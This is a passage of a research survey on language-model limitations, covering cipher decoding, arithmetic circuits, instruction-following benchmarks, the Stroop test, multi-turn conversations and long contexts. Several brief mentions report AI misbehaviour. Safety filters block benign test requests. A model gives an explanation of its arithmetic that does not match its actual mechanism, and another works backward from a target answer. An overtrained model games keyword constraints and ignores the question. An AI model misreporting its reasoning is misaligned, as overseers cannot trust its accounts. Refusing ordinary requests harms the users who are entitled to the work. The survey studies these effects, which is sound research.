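McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests with the reasoning model o1-preview. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between the least and most likely sentences was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with GPT-4's 38. o1-preview also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

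With o1-preview, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. GPT-4 formed 76% of acronyms correctly from the first letters of words but only 3% from the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. The difference came back when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. o1-preview decoded less likely sentences better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, and when all the words in a list began with "i", it sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Reasoning apparently gave it a procedure that worked for both common and rare tasks, but it sometimes needed many more tokens for the rare task even when the scores were equal.

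*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency to produce plausible text. It gave 18 models three examples of a cipher and asked them to decode a new message. The models often replaced words with synonyms. Decoding a letter wrongly would almost never produce a synonym, so these models must have decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59% to 25% and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%.

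These low scores also reflect failures to identify the cipher. When Li and colleagues told the models which cipher was used, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 32 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by only five.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on 25 texts made of real words and 25 made of nonsense. When it decoded real words, GPT-4o wrote out its steps and got 100% right with a shift of 3, 80% with 6 and 68% with 9. Musawi and Lu attribute this decline to memorised examples and conclude that the model's ability doesn't generalise. But on nonsense it scored 28%, 40% and 32%, so it did no better with the well-known shift of 3. With so few texts, the differences between those three scores could be chance, which is what one would expect from an unreliable procedure that works for any shift. Memorisation fits the encoding results better.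 When encoding, GPT-4o gave only an answer, and it got 64% of the real-word texts right with a shift of 3 and none with 6 or 9.

The evidence from newer models is limited. In April 2026, Sweigart gave several chatbots one rot-13 message asking them to call the user "Christopher" (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). GPT-5.2 Instant, a DeepSeek model and Gemini 3 Pro all did so. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no answer because its safety filter stopped the chat, so its ability to decode wasn't tested. The message was also the easiest kind to decode, an ordinary sentence in the most familiar cipher, and GPT-4 already got about half of those right in 2023. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 models shift letters by one place, but measured how accuracy changed with length, not with the likelihood of the answer.

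Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured a related bias directly. They gave three small models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. The letters contained no clue, yet each model favoured certain shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly preferred one small shift, perhaps because of Caesar's cipher. The experiment shows which shifts a model prefers when it has no evidence, but not how often that preference overrides good evidence.

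The first reasoning models were thus still biased towards likely answers, though the gap between their performance on common and rare tasks had already shrunk a great deal. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of likely and unlikely sentences on the leading models of 2026, so the size of the bias in those models is unknown.

### Bias alongside a procedure

GPT-4's 13% accuracy on shuffled sentences would be weak evidence by itself, but random slips alone can't explain the gap between 13% and 51%. McCoy and colleagues predicted the gap, and then the kind of wrong answer, so it is hard to dismiss the gap as a pattern that someone found by searching through failures.

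We still can't tell from the prediction whether the model has a decoding procedure. A person reading smudged handwriting also guesses unclear words from context, and would sometimes read "owl" as "own". McCoy and colleagues expect that people would make similar substitutions in their test. Relying on context is the best strategy when the letters are uncertain and most messages make sense. The bias shows that GPT-4 was uncertain about the letters and filled the gaps with likely text. Only the written steps showed that it also had a partly working decoding procedure.

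*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the cipher study as an analysis at the computational level, which concerns the problem a system has learned to solve. Many internal mechanisms could solve the same problem. For addition, researchers have studied the internal mechanism directly.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, searched several open models for the neurons that matter when a model answers a short arithmetic question immediately. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit it. The researchers classified one neuron, which raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005", as responding to results between 4 and 6. They found no sign of the method children learn at school.

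None of these neurons can add alone, but together they can single out an answer. As an invented example, suppose that for 36 + 59 one group of neurons makes results from 80 to 99 more likely, another does the same for results from 90 to 109, and a third for results ending in 5. Only 95 fits all three. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work together in no particular order. They conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor simply recall memorised sums.

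This account predicts some errors. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one pattern, the model did worse on sums that fit the pattern than on other sums. This is good evidence that the neurons do what the account claims. It is weaker evidence about which sums an undamaged model will get wrong, because those errors depend on how the remaining rules overlap.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic published a more detailed account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method, which replaces parts of the network with a more interpretable substitute that imitates them, so that researchers can trace which internal features contribute to an answer. Because the trace describes the substitute, they have to check it by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

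The researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum from the approximate sizes of the two numbers. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The model combined the estimate, around 92, with the last digit, 5, to get 95.

When asked how it had found the answer, the model gave a different explanation, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the standard explanation in training text, and a model can learn to reproduce it separately from learning to add. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes another mismatch, in which the model started from the number a calculation was supposed to reach and found steps leading to it. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of its mechanism. The letters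 GPT-4 wrote while decoding are better evidence, because replacing them with asterisks made its answers worse.

The two-path method differs from the one taught in school, but by Millière and Rathkopf's standard it still counts as adding if it works for new sums.

Errors could help tell the two methods apart. If the last digit is 5, the nearby candidates are 85, 95 and 105. Any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95, so a small error in the estimate doesn't change the answer. A larger error should make the answer exactly ten too high or too low. Forgetting to carry the 1 in the school method would also give 85, but it can't give 105. It also can't cause an error in 32 + 45, which has no carry, whereas a bad estimate could give 67 or 87 instead of 77.

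Researchers could look for this pattern in sums hard enough that the model gets some of them wrong. If the wrong answers were sometimes ten too high and sometimes ten too low, with or without a carry, that would support the two-path account. If they were always ten too low and occurred only in sums with a carry, the model would more likely be using the method it describes. The sum Anthropic traced can't settle this because the model got it right.

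## Following instructions about format and wording

Unlike a coded message, which has one right answer, a request for exactly 50 words without the letter "e" has many. Anyone can check an answer in a minute, but both the word count and the ban on "e" are still difficult for a language model.

The ban on "e" is hard to follow because models read and write tokens. "The" is normally a single token, so a model can avoid it only if it has learned how the word is spelled. The ban also rules out "he", "she", "we" and every past tense in "-ed". These are often among the most likely next words, and GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers showed how strongly a word's likelihood can lead the model to a wrong answer. The word limit is hard to meet because it applies to the whole text. A model that answers at once has to keep count as it writes and begin a final sentence that will end on the fiftieth word, because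 it can't delete words it has already written.

Drafting removes that last difficulty and makes the counting easier. Suppose a draft includes "Tom took the train to Paris yesterday". Changing "the" to "a" doesn't affect the word count, but changing "yesterday" to "a day ago" adds two words, so the model has to cut words elsewhere and count again. It can number the words as it goes, which should be easier than numbering identical letters. Drafting helps less with spelling, because a model that misses an "e" in a word will probably miss it again when checking, unless it spells the word out.

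### One constraint at a time

The best-known test of whether models follow such requests is IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. It has 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, and a short program can check each one. IFEval no longer separates the best models. On the leaderboard in LLM Reference's *IFEval*, the top score in October 2026 was 96.8%, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, came second.

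Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that models had learned the 25 types rather than a general skill. Their benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new types of constraint to previously unreleased prompts from real users. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored below 50%, and the researchers conclude that most models overfit to the old constraints. They are probably right, but the gap in scores exaggerates the problem because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. One requires two statements for every question throughout the reply, which is harder than leaving out commas even for a model with a general skill.

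Some kinds of constraint are much harder than others for the same model. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rate on each constraint when it was the only one in the prompt.

| Constraint | GPT-4o's success rate |
|---|---|
| No commas | 100% |
| Include given keywords | 98% |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 96% |
| Avoid given words | 95% |
| Character count | 81% |
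| Sentence count | 73% |
| Count of a specific character | 62% |

A model can apply a ban word by word as it writes, whereas a count depends on the whole text, and some counts also depend on letters that aren't visible in the tokens. The results in the table mostly fit this distinction. Keyword counts are the exception, perhaps because the numbers were small. Meeting several keyword counts at once can be much harder. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists an IFBench item with a solve rate of zero, which asks for "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times and "labyrinth" five times. A model with room to draft ought to manage that, so it is worth checking the grading program before attributing the failures to the models.

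IFBench also has a version in which the model receives a finished reply and only has to rewrite it to meet a constraint. After extra training on constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% when it wrote from scratch and 71.7% when it rewrote. We would expect this gap if much of the difficulty comes from having to write a reply and meet a constraint at the same time. But when Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base version of the same model, which had no earlier chat training, it scored higher from scratch (55.8%) than when rewriting (50.0%).

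The extra training rewarded a model whenever a program confirmed that its reply met the constraints. Although the training used none of IFBench's constraint types, it raised the IFBench score of one small model, a version of Tülu 3, from 25.5% to 44.6%. That model's score on constraints about individual words rose from 7% to 48%. Practice on other constraints therefore removed a good part of a deficit that could easily have looked like a missing ability.

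Some of the gain came with worse performance on the task itself. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and also required certain keywords, highlighting and a length of at least 972 words. An overtrained model repeated the keywords in bold and never mentioned the prices. A judge model given the prompts without their constraints preferred the replies from before the training. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, the replies improved, but the IFBench score rose only to 30%. A compliance score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model can meet the constraint while answering the question.

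### Hundreds of constraints at once

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The way performance declined as the list grew was related to a model's size and reasoning ability.

This test, IFScale, scores each word separately, so the p^n formula can't explain the decline. A model that was equally reliable on every word would get the same percentage with ten words as with 500, so the models' reliability per word must have fallen as the list grew.

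A year later, the software company Arize repeated the test and found that the leading models included all 500 words. Arize then lengthened the list until the models failed, and describes the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*.

| Model | Result on longer lists | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Declines from about 750 words, with nearly half missing at 2,000 | Leaves words out |
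| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half missing at 5,000 | Leaves words out, or a safety filter blocks the request |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip | Sometimes stops partway and apologises |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Very good up to 5,000, then erratic | Uses up its output allowance on reasoning |

Only the omissions look like losing track of instructions. Gemini reached a length limit, and GPT-5.5 gave up, much as some models do on the Tower of Hanoi. Claude's filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which were more likely to appear in longer lists, so Arize had to remove risky words from the vocabulary. A single curve of accuracy against list length would have hidden these different causes.

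The test is lenient because including a keyword is among the easiest constraints for a model to meet, and including one word rarely prevents it from including another. In a timetable, by contrast, each assignment restricts the next. Arize acknowledges that its result does not prove models can follow 2,000 instructions of every kind.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva varies the number of constraints a reply must meet at the same time. Models often handle the individual constraints well but do worse on the combination. Vasileva calls this change a phase transition in the paper's subtitle. When a score requires every constraint to hold, the p^n formula already predicts a steep drop. A model that met each of ten constraints 81% of the time, GPT-4o's rate for character counts, would meet all ten in 12% of its replies.

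### When reasoning makes compliance worse

Drafting helps with a word limit, but *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that visible reasoning usually made models worse at following instructions. The study gave 14 models IFEval's 541 prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and scored only the final answers. Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Mixtral, the exception, rose from 53.0% to 56.4%.

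The effect was much smaller in models trained specifically to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it, a difference of at most six constraints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, but the two also differ in their training. The large losses are therefore better evidence about prompting older models to think aloud than about reasoning models.

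Li and colleagues read the replies and found that reasoning helped with fiddly requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times or exactly 15 capitalised words. It hurt when the model planned the content and neglected a simple rule, or added something meant to help that broke one. For example, a model told to reply only in a foreign language might add an English translation. The model can write without adding English, so this failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

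They also measured attention and found that a model attended less to the constraints while writing its answer if it had reasoned first. That could explain the lapses, but the drop could also be partly a by-product of length, because a fixed amount of attention is spread over the reasoning as well as the prompt. By contrast, *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that seven models solving maths problems under added constraints attended more to the constraints when they failed than when they succeeded. Both findings can hold, since the first is about broken constraints and the second is about wrong mathematics, but neither shows that attention caused the failures. To test that, researchers would have to change the attention and see whether the answers changed.

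Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met 63.6% of IFEval's constraints without reasoning, 57.7% with reasoning, and 74.3% when it also reviewed its answers. The model could evidently use the instructions already in the prompt to find and correct some of its own violations. Very small models couldn't do this. Llama 3.2 1B dropped from 40.7% to 34.9% when it reviewed its answers.

### Signals before the first word

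A model that breaks a rule and can then spot the violation seems to have encoded the rule without following it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for evidence of this in open models. They recorded the activations before a model began its reply and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the reply would comply. Given one reply that complied and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe failed on types of instruction missing from its training data.

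Next, they shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with success, and compliance rose by two to six percentage points. The direction therefore has a small influence on what the model writes.

The word "know" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports. If clumsily worded prompts fail more often, a probe that detects clumsy wording will predict failure, even if the model has no internal representation that it is about to break a rule. Heo and colleagues found that the direction was tied to how the prompt was phrased. If the model had a general sense of whether it would follow an instruction, the probe should also have worked on new types of instruction, and it didn't. The simplest interpretation is that some phrasings put the model in a state where it is more likely to comply, and the probe detects that state.

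To show that a model registers an instruction but fails to act on it, researchers would need to find the instruction itself in the activations during a failed reply. For example, when a model writes its 51st word, its activations would still have to encode that the limit was 50 and not 60. Even then, that information might not affect what the model writes, as with some of the counts that probes recovered from models that miscounted.

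*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measures whether an answer is of the right kind as well as whether it is exactly correct. For example, a model that names the wrong city when asked for a capital has followed the instruction but got the fact wrong. Most of the models gave the right kind of answer more than half the time on most tasks. This measure identifies instructions that took effect even though the answer was wrong. It can't distinguish an instruction that the model registered but didn't follow from one it never registered, because the output looks the same in both cases.

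### The em dash

ChatGPT was long notorious for its em dashes, and users couldn't stop it from using them even with an explicit instruction, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI finally fixes ChatGPT's 'em dash' problem*. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a fix. He said ChatGPT now "finally does what it's supposed to do" when users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, the standing preferences it applies to every chat.

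The rule requires no counting or knowledge of spelling. GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas every time in the single-constraint test, so an inability to leave out punctuation probably doesn't explain the failure. More plausibly, training had given ChatGPT a habit strong enough to override a standing instruction.

Altman announced the result without explaining the method. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published the same week, introduced a model it described as better at following instructions, so further training is the most likely cause. If so, the earlier failure was never evidence of a limit built into this type of network, though it was good evidence that ChatGPT would keep using em dashes when users banned them.

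The repair is limited evidence about the earlier mechanism. Training may have strengthened a general link between instructions and punctuation that had been too weak to override the habit, or it may have taught the model one special case. Telling ChatGPT to avoid other punctuation marks it often uses would help distinguish these possibilities, because a general link should cover those marks too.

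IFBench's training experiments suggest that some failures occur because models learn special cases of an instruction rather than its general meaning. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on limits such as "at most 30 sentences", always with numbers between 20 and 40, and tested it with limits between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than models whose training had included the tested range. If it had fully learned what "at most" means, it should have done as well as they did.

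### Naming the colour instead of reading the word

Psychologists have used the Stroop task since the 1930s to study how habit interferes with following instructions. People see colour words in mismatched ink, such as "BLUE" in red, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that it slows them down, but they stay accurate even on long lists.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the Stroop task to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), using images of up to 40 words. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives the scores for words that didn't match their colours. GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten, 22% in lists of 20 and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. In lists that mixed matching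 and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones fell almost to zero, according to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*.

The controls make this failure more informative than most. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models named the colours of strings such as "XXXX" almost perfectly. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, they also read the words almost perfectly when reading was the task. The models' poor recognition of colours or losing their place in a long list is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the collapse, which requires both a long list and a competing word.

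Shown a list of ten mismatched colour words with no instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it as a Stroop test but still got three of the ten colours wrong, so a failure to recognise the task doesn't explain the errors.

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the architecture, arguing that transformers have no explicit mechanism that lets a goal suppress a habit and can only weaken the habit. In September 2025 they ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvement. But the comparison was between transformers and people, who differ in far more than architecture, so it can't show that the architecture caused the collapse. Patel also told Dolan that with more training data, models could probably handle longer lists reliably, though only through control specific to that task.

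Self-conditioning might explain the effect of length without any special weakness in suppressing habits, because each word that a model reads out by mistake could make it more likely to read out the next. Mixed lists would make this worse, because both rules produce the same answer when word and ink match, so a run of matching items does not show which rule to follow. Replacing a model's early answers with correct ones, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals, would test this explanation.

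GPT-5 does the task perfectly when it writes and runs code. Patel counts that as dodging the test, like a person who blurs their vision to avoid reading the words. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a model suppresses reading, but it makes the low scores a poor guide to whether GPT-5 can name the colours in a list.

Performance also depends on model size. *CogBattery* (2026) gave many models a text version of the Stroop task, and their accuracy dropped from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on mismatched ones. People's accuracy dropped from 97.6% to 92.5%. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the drop was only about nine percentage points larger than the human one, and only four of them showed a larger drop than people did. This version doesn't test long lists, so it doesn't contradict Patel's main result. But it is evidence against a general inability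 to hold back a habitual response. So is another *CogBattery* task, in which participants must respond to most signals but not to others. When they should have held back, people responded 21% of the time, and none of the nine large models ever did.

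## Staying consistent over long texts and conversations

Most tests of instruction-following put every requirement in one message, but people who use chatbots often add requirements as they think of them, so the model has to revise work it has already done. Over a long conversation or document, it may contradict something the user said earlier, drift away from the request or write much less than the user wanted. Experiments have traced these failures to different causes, though together they can look like a general inability to keep track of a long text.

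### The same request in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same 600 requests, giving each request either in a single message or in pieces over several. One request asks how long Jay will need to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then supplies one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which fact to reveal next and rewording it to suit the conversation.

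Splitting a request into pieces could lose information, so the researchers also gave models all the pieces as a list in one message. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Original request | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Querying a database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
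| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were about 5% lower with the list than with the original request, but 39% lower in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of the time, lost about as much as Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when the request came in only two pieces, so the length of the conversation is unlikely to be the main cause. The rules for the first four tasks favoured the conversations, because a model could answer after every message and the conversation ended as soon as an answer was right.

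Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. A new sentence adds to a translation without changing the rest, whereas a new fact about snowballs can change the whole answer. The models apparently have trouble revising an answer, so splitting a task across several turns has little effect on their performance when no revision is needed.

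### Aptitude and unreliability

The researchers ran each request ten times in each format to find out whether the models had become worse or only less predictable. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a request, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The 90th percentile is roughly the model's score in the best tenth of runs. Here are some invented scores for one request, sorted from worst to best.

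| | Ten scores | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, request at once | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 15 |
| Model A, in conversation | 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 58 | 90 | 70 |
| Model B, in conversation | 50, 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 60, 60, 65, 65 | 58 | 65 | 15 |

Both models lose 30 points on average. Model A can still score nearly as well as before, but it often fails badly. Model B's scores are as consistent as before, but they are never high.

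The real models were more like model A. Their aptitude fell by an average of 16% in conversation, while their unreliability rose by 112%. For the same request, their best and worst runs typically differed by about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lose reliability rather than ability.

That conclusion depends partly on how the two measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. In ten runs of such a request, two passes are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures are enough for a 10th percentile of 0. A model that passes eight times out of ten therefore gets the same aptitude and unreliability as one that passes twice. A model with a 60% chance of passing each request would have an average aptitude of almost 100, whatever caused its failures.

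High aptitude is still good evidence that a model has an ability if the task is hard to get right by guessing. A model that writes a correct database query in two of ten runs can't have done so by luck, so it must have some way of producing the query. But aptitude is a poor measure of how much competence a model has, because competence concerns ideal conditions and even the best of ten awkward conversations doesn't provide them. The score on the complete request is a better measure.

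### Early answers

A model told that Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour may answer "three hours". When the user adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, the right answer becomes five hours, and the model has to discard its first answer. The researchers suspect that models fill in missing details too early and then rely too heavily on what they have written.

On the programming and maths tasks, models scored 31 on average when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 when they waited until the last fifth. Correct programs from conversations were also 27% longer than correct programs written in one go, perhaps because they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. The link between timing and score may not be causal, since a model may wait longer when the missing details are easy to spot. Telling models to wait to answer until the user says the request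 is complete would test this directly.

In a more informative experiment, the user ended the conversation with a message that repeated every piece. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model had scored 90.9 when it received the same list without a prior conversation. The model no longer had to find facts in earlier messages, so the remaining gap of 14 points presumably comes from the earlier conversation, which includes its own wrong answers. Self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes after earlier ones, would have this effect.

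Random sampling explains little of the variation between runs of a conversation. When GPT-4o received the complete request, setting the temperature to zero reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, its unreliability remained at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models can still produce different outputs at temperature zero, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

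Some of the unreliability comes from the simulated user rather than the model being tested. In tests of GPT-4o-mini, lowering only the user's temperature from one to zero reduced unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5. In an example from a related study, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the simulated user worded one clue 11 different ways in 15 conversations.

Later studies have found similar drops. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, which lost between 14 and 22 points. The models that did best on complete requests didn't always lose the least. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users also changed their minds, and newer models such as DeepSeek V3.2 lost up to about 30% of their original score. On software tasks, GPT-5.1 often reached its limit of 100 tool calls, so some of its failures came from limited resources.

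*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used conversations with real patients, in which GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This test is more realistic, but its result is harder to interpret because a patient's second question may be harder than the first. Showing that the conversation caused the drop would require a comparison that keeps the task fixed.

### Replies that stop too soon

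Models can stop writing early for reasons other than losing track. In the best-studied case, *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words on subjects such as the Roman Empire. None could write much more than 2,000 words, although models of the time could read 100,000 tokens.

A model ends its reply by producing a special token. It learns when to do so largely from the example conversations that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot. The researchers suspected that these examples were too short. To test this, they trained one open model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of the same collection of examples, which excluded replies longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The resulting models' longest replies were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 2,000 words added back only about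 2% of the examples but doubled the length of the longest reply.

They then added 6,000 examples of between 2,000 and 32,000 words. GPT-4o wrote these by planning each text and then writing it one paragraph at a time, with all the earlier paragraphs in view. After training on them, GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.1 8B could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single reply. Their architecture hadn't changed, so it can't have caused the 2,000-word limit. GPT-4o could also write at length, since it reached about 20,000 words when it worked paragraph by paragraph.

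Training on long examples wasn't enough by itself. In another version, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 long texts from the web and had a model write instructions to fit them. Training on these pairs didn't improve results on requests for more than 4,000 words. They blame messy texts and unrealistic instructions, which is plausible, though they didn't test the two causes separately.

The study provides less evidence about consistency than about length. A judge model gave the longest texts from the retrained GLM-4-9B a quality score of 77 out of 100, compared with 86 for the shortest, but the researchers didn't count contradictions. When GPT-4o wrote each paragraph without seeing the earlier ones, its texts became less coherent. A model that can't see earlier paragraphs may well contradict them. It can also contradict text that is in its context, either because it doesn't find the relevant passage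 or because it finds the passage and fails to use it.

### Finding information and using it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate failures to retrieve information from failures to use it. They put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the facts and the question in short problems. In separate tasks, they asked models to recite the facts and question word for word and to solve the problem. With the longest essays, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24% lower than without the essays.

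Blank spaces also hurt performance, so distraction by the essays wasn't the whole cause. In one example, a model was told that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46, and then had to find x3 after 25,000 spaces. It correctly wrote that x2 equals 100. A few lines later, it concluded that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2. It had already written that value in its own reasoning, so it didn't fail because it couldn't find the information in the prompt.

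Larger commercial models were less affected. GPT-4o added three numbers from a list of 50 perfectly with 30,000 spaces in between, but its score on school maths problems fell by seven points. Gemini 2.0 scored slightly higher on the maths problems with the spaces than without them.

In their most drastic test, the researchers blocked the two open models from attending to the filler, leaving only the gap in position between the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell, which they took as evidence that length alone hurts performance. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) casts doubt on this. In a task that only required looking up a value, blocking the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Blocking itself evidently disrupts the models, perhaps because such gaps are rare in training.

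In that study, the models did lose most of their accuracy when the filler included a few sentences that resembled the facts but contradicted them. The models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the task tested finding facts rather than using them. The result therefore weakens the evidence from the test with blocked filler but doesn't explain why a model that can recite a problem fails to solve it.

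In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B looked up a fact perfectly in texts of up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy in following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. A single figure for how much text a model can handle would not show this difference between the two abilities.

Reciting a fact on request also doesn't prove that a model would look it up while solving a problem. *RecaLLM* (2026) had models look up a value either immediately or after solving a maths problem that told them which value to find. They solved the maths well but did much worse at the lookup afterwards. Even when given the correct label and the exact words leading up to the value, models often invented the value instead of copying it, so the failure isn't clearly one of either finding information or using it.

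Long contexts can also make models reason less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer inputs halved it. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. This resembles the timetable dialogues, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned less and produced a worse plan. Shortened reasoning would be an auxiliary factor, and higher reasoning settings should reduce its effect. *CL-bench* (2026) found that these settings helped more with longer texts, although every model still got worse as the text grew.

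The simplest remedy is also the best evidence about the cause. Du and colleagues had Mistral 7B recite the relevant facts, then gave it a new prompt containing only its recitation and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the original text, this raised its accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could therefore both find the facts and reason about them, but it often failed to answer correctly when the long text was still in its context.

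### Systematic and random errors

If a model fails for different reasons in different runs, its mistakes should vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much they do. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic and uses a standard statistical identity:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and four runs give 104, 116, 104 and 116. The average is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. Each answer is 6 away from the average, so the variance is 36. The average squared error is 136, and 26% of it comes from variance. The researchers call this share error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they apply a similar formula to the probabilities the model gives each option.

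The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, usually at least 30 times per question, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The random share was larger for questions on which models reasoned longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. The runs with longer reasoning still had a larger random share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

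In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors that were random fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems' failures on complex tasks will tend to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

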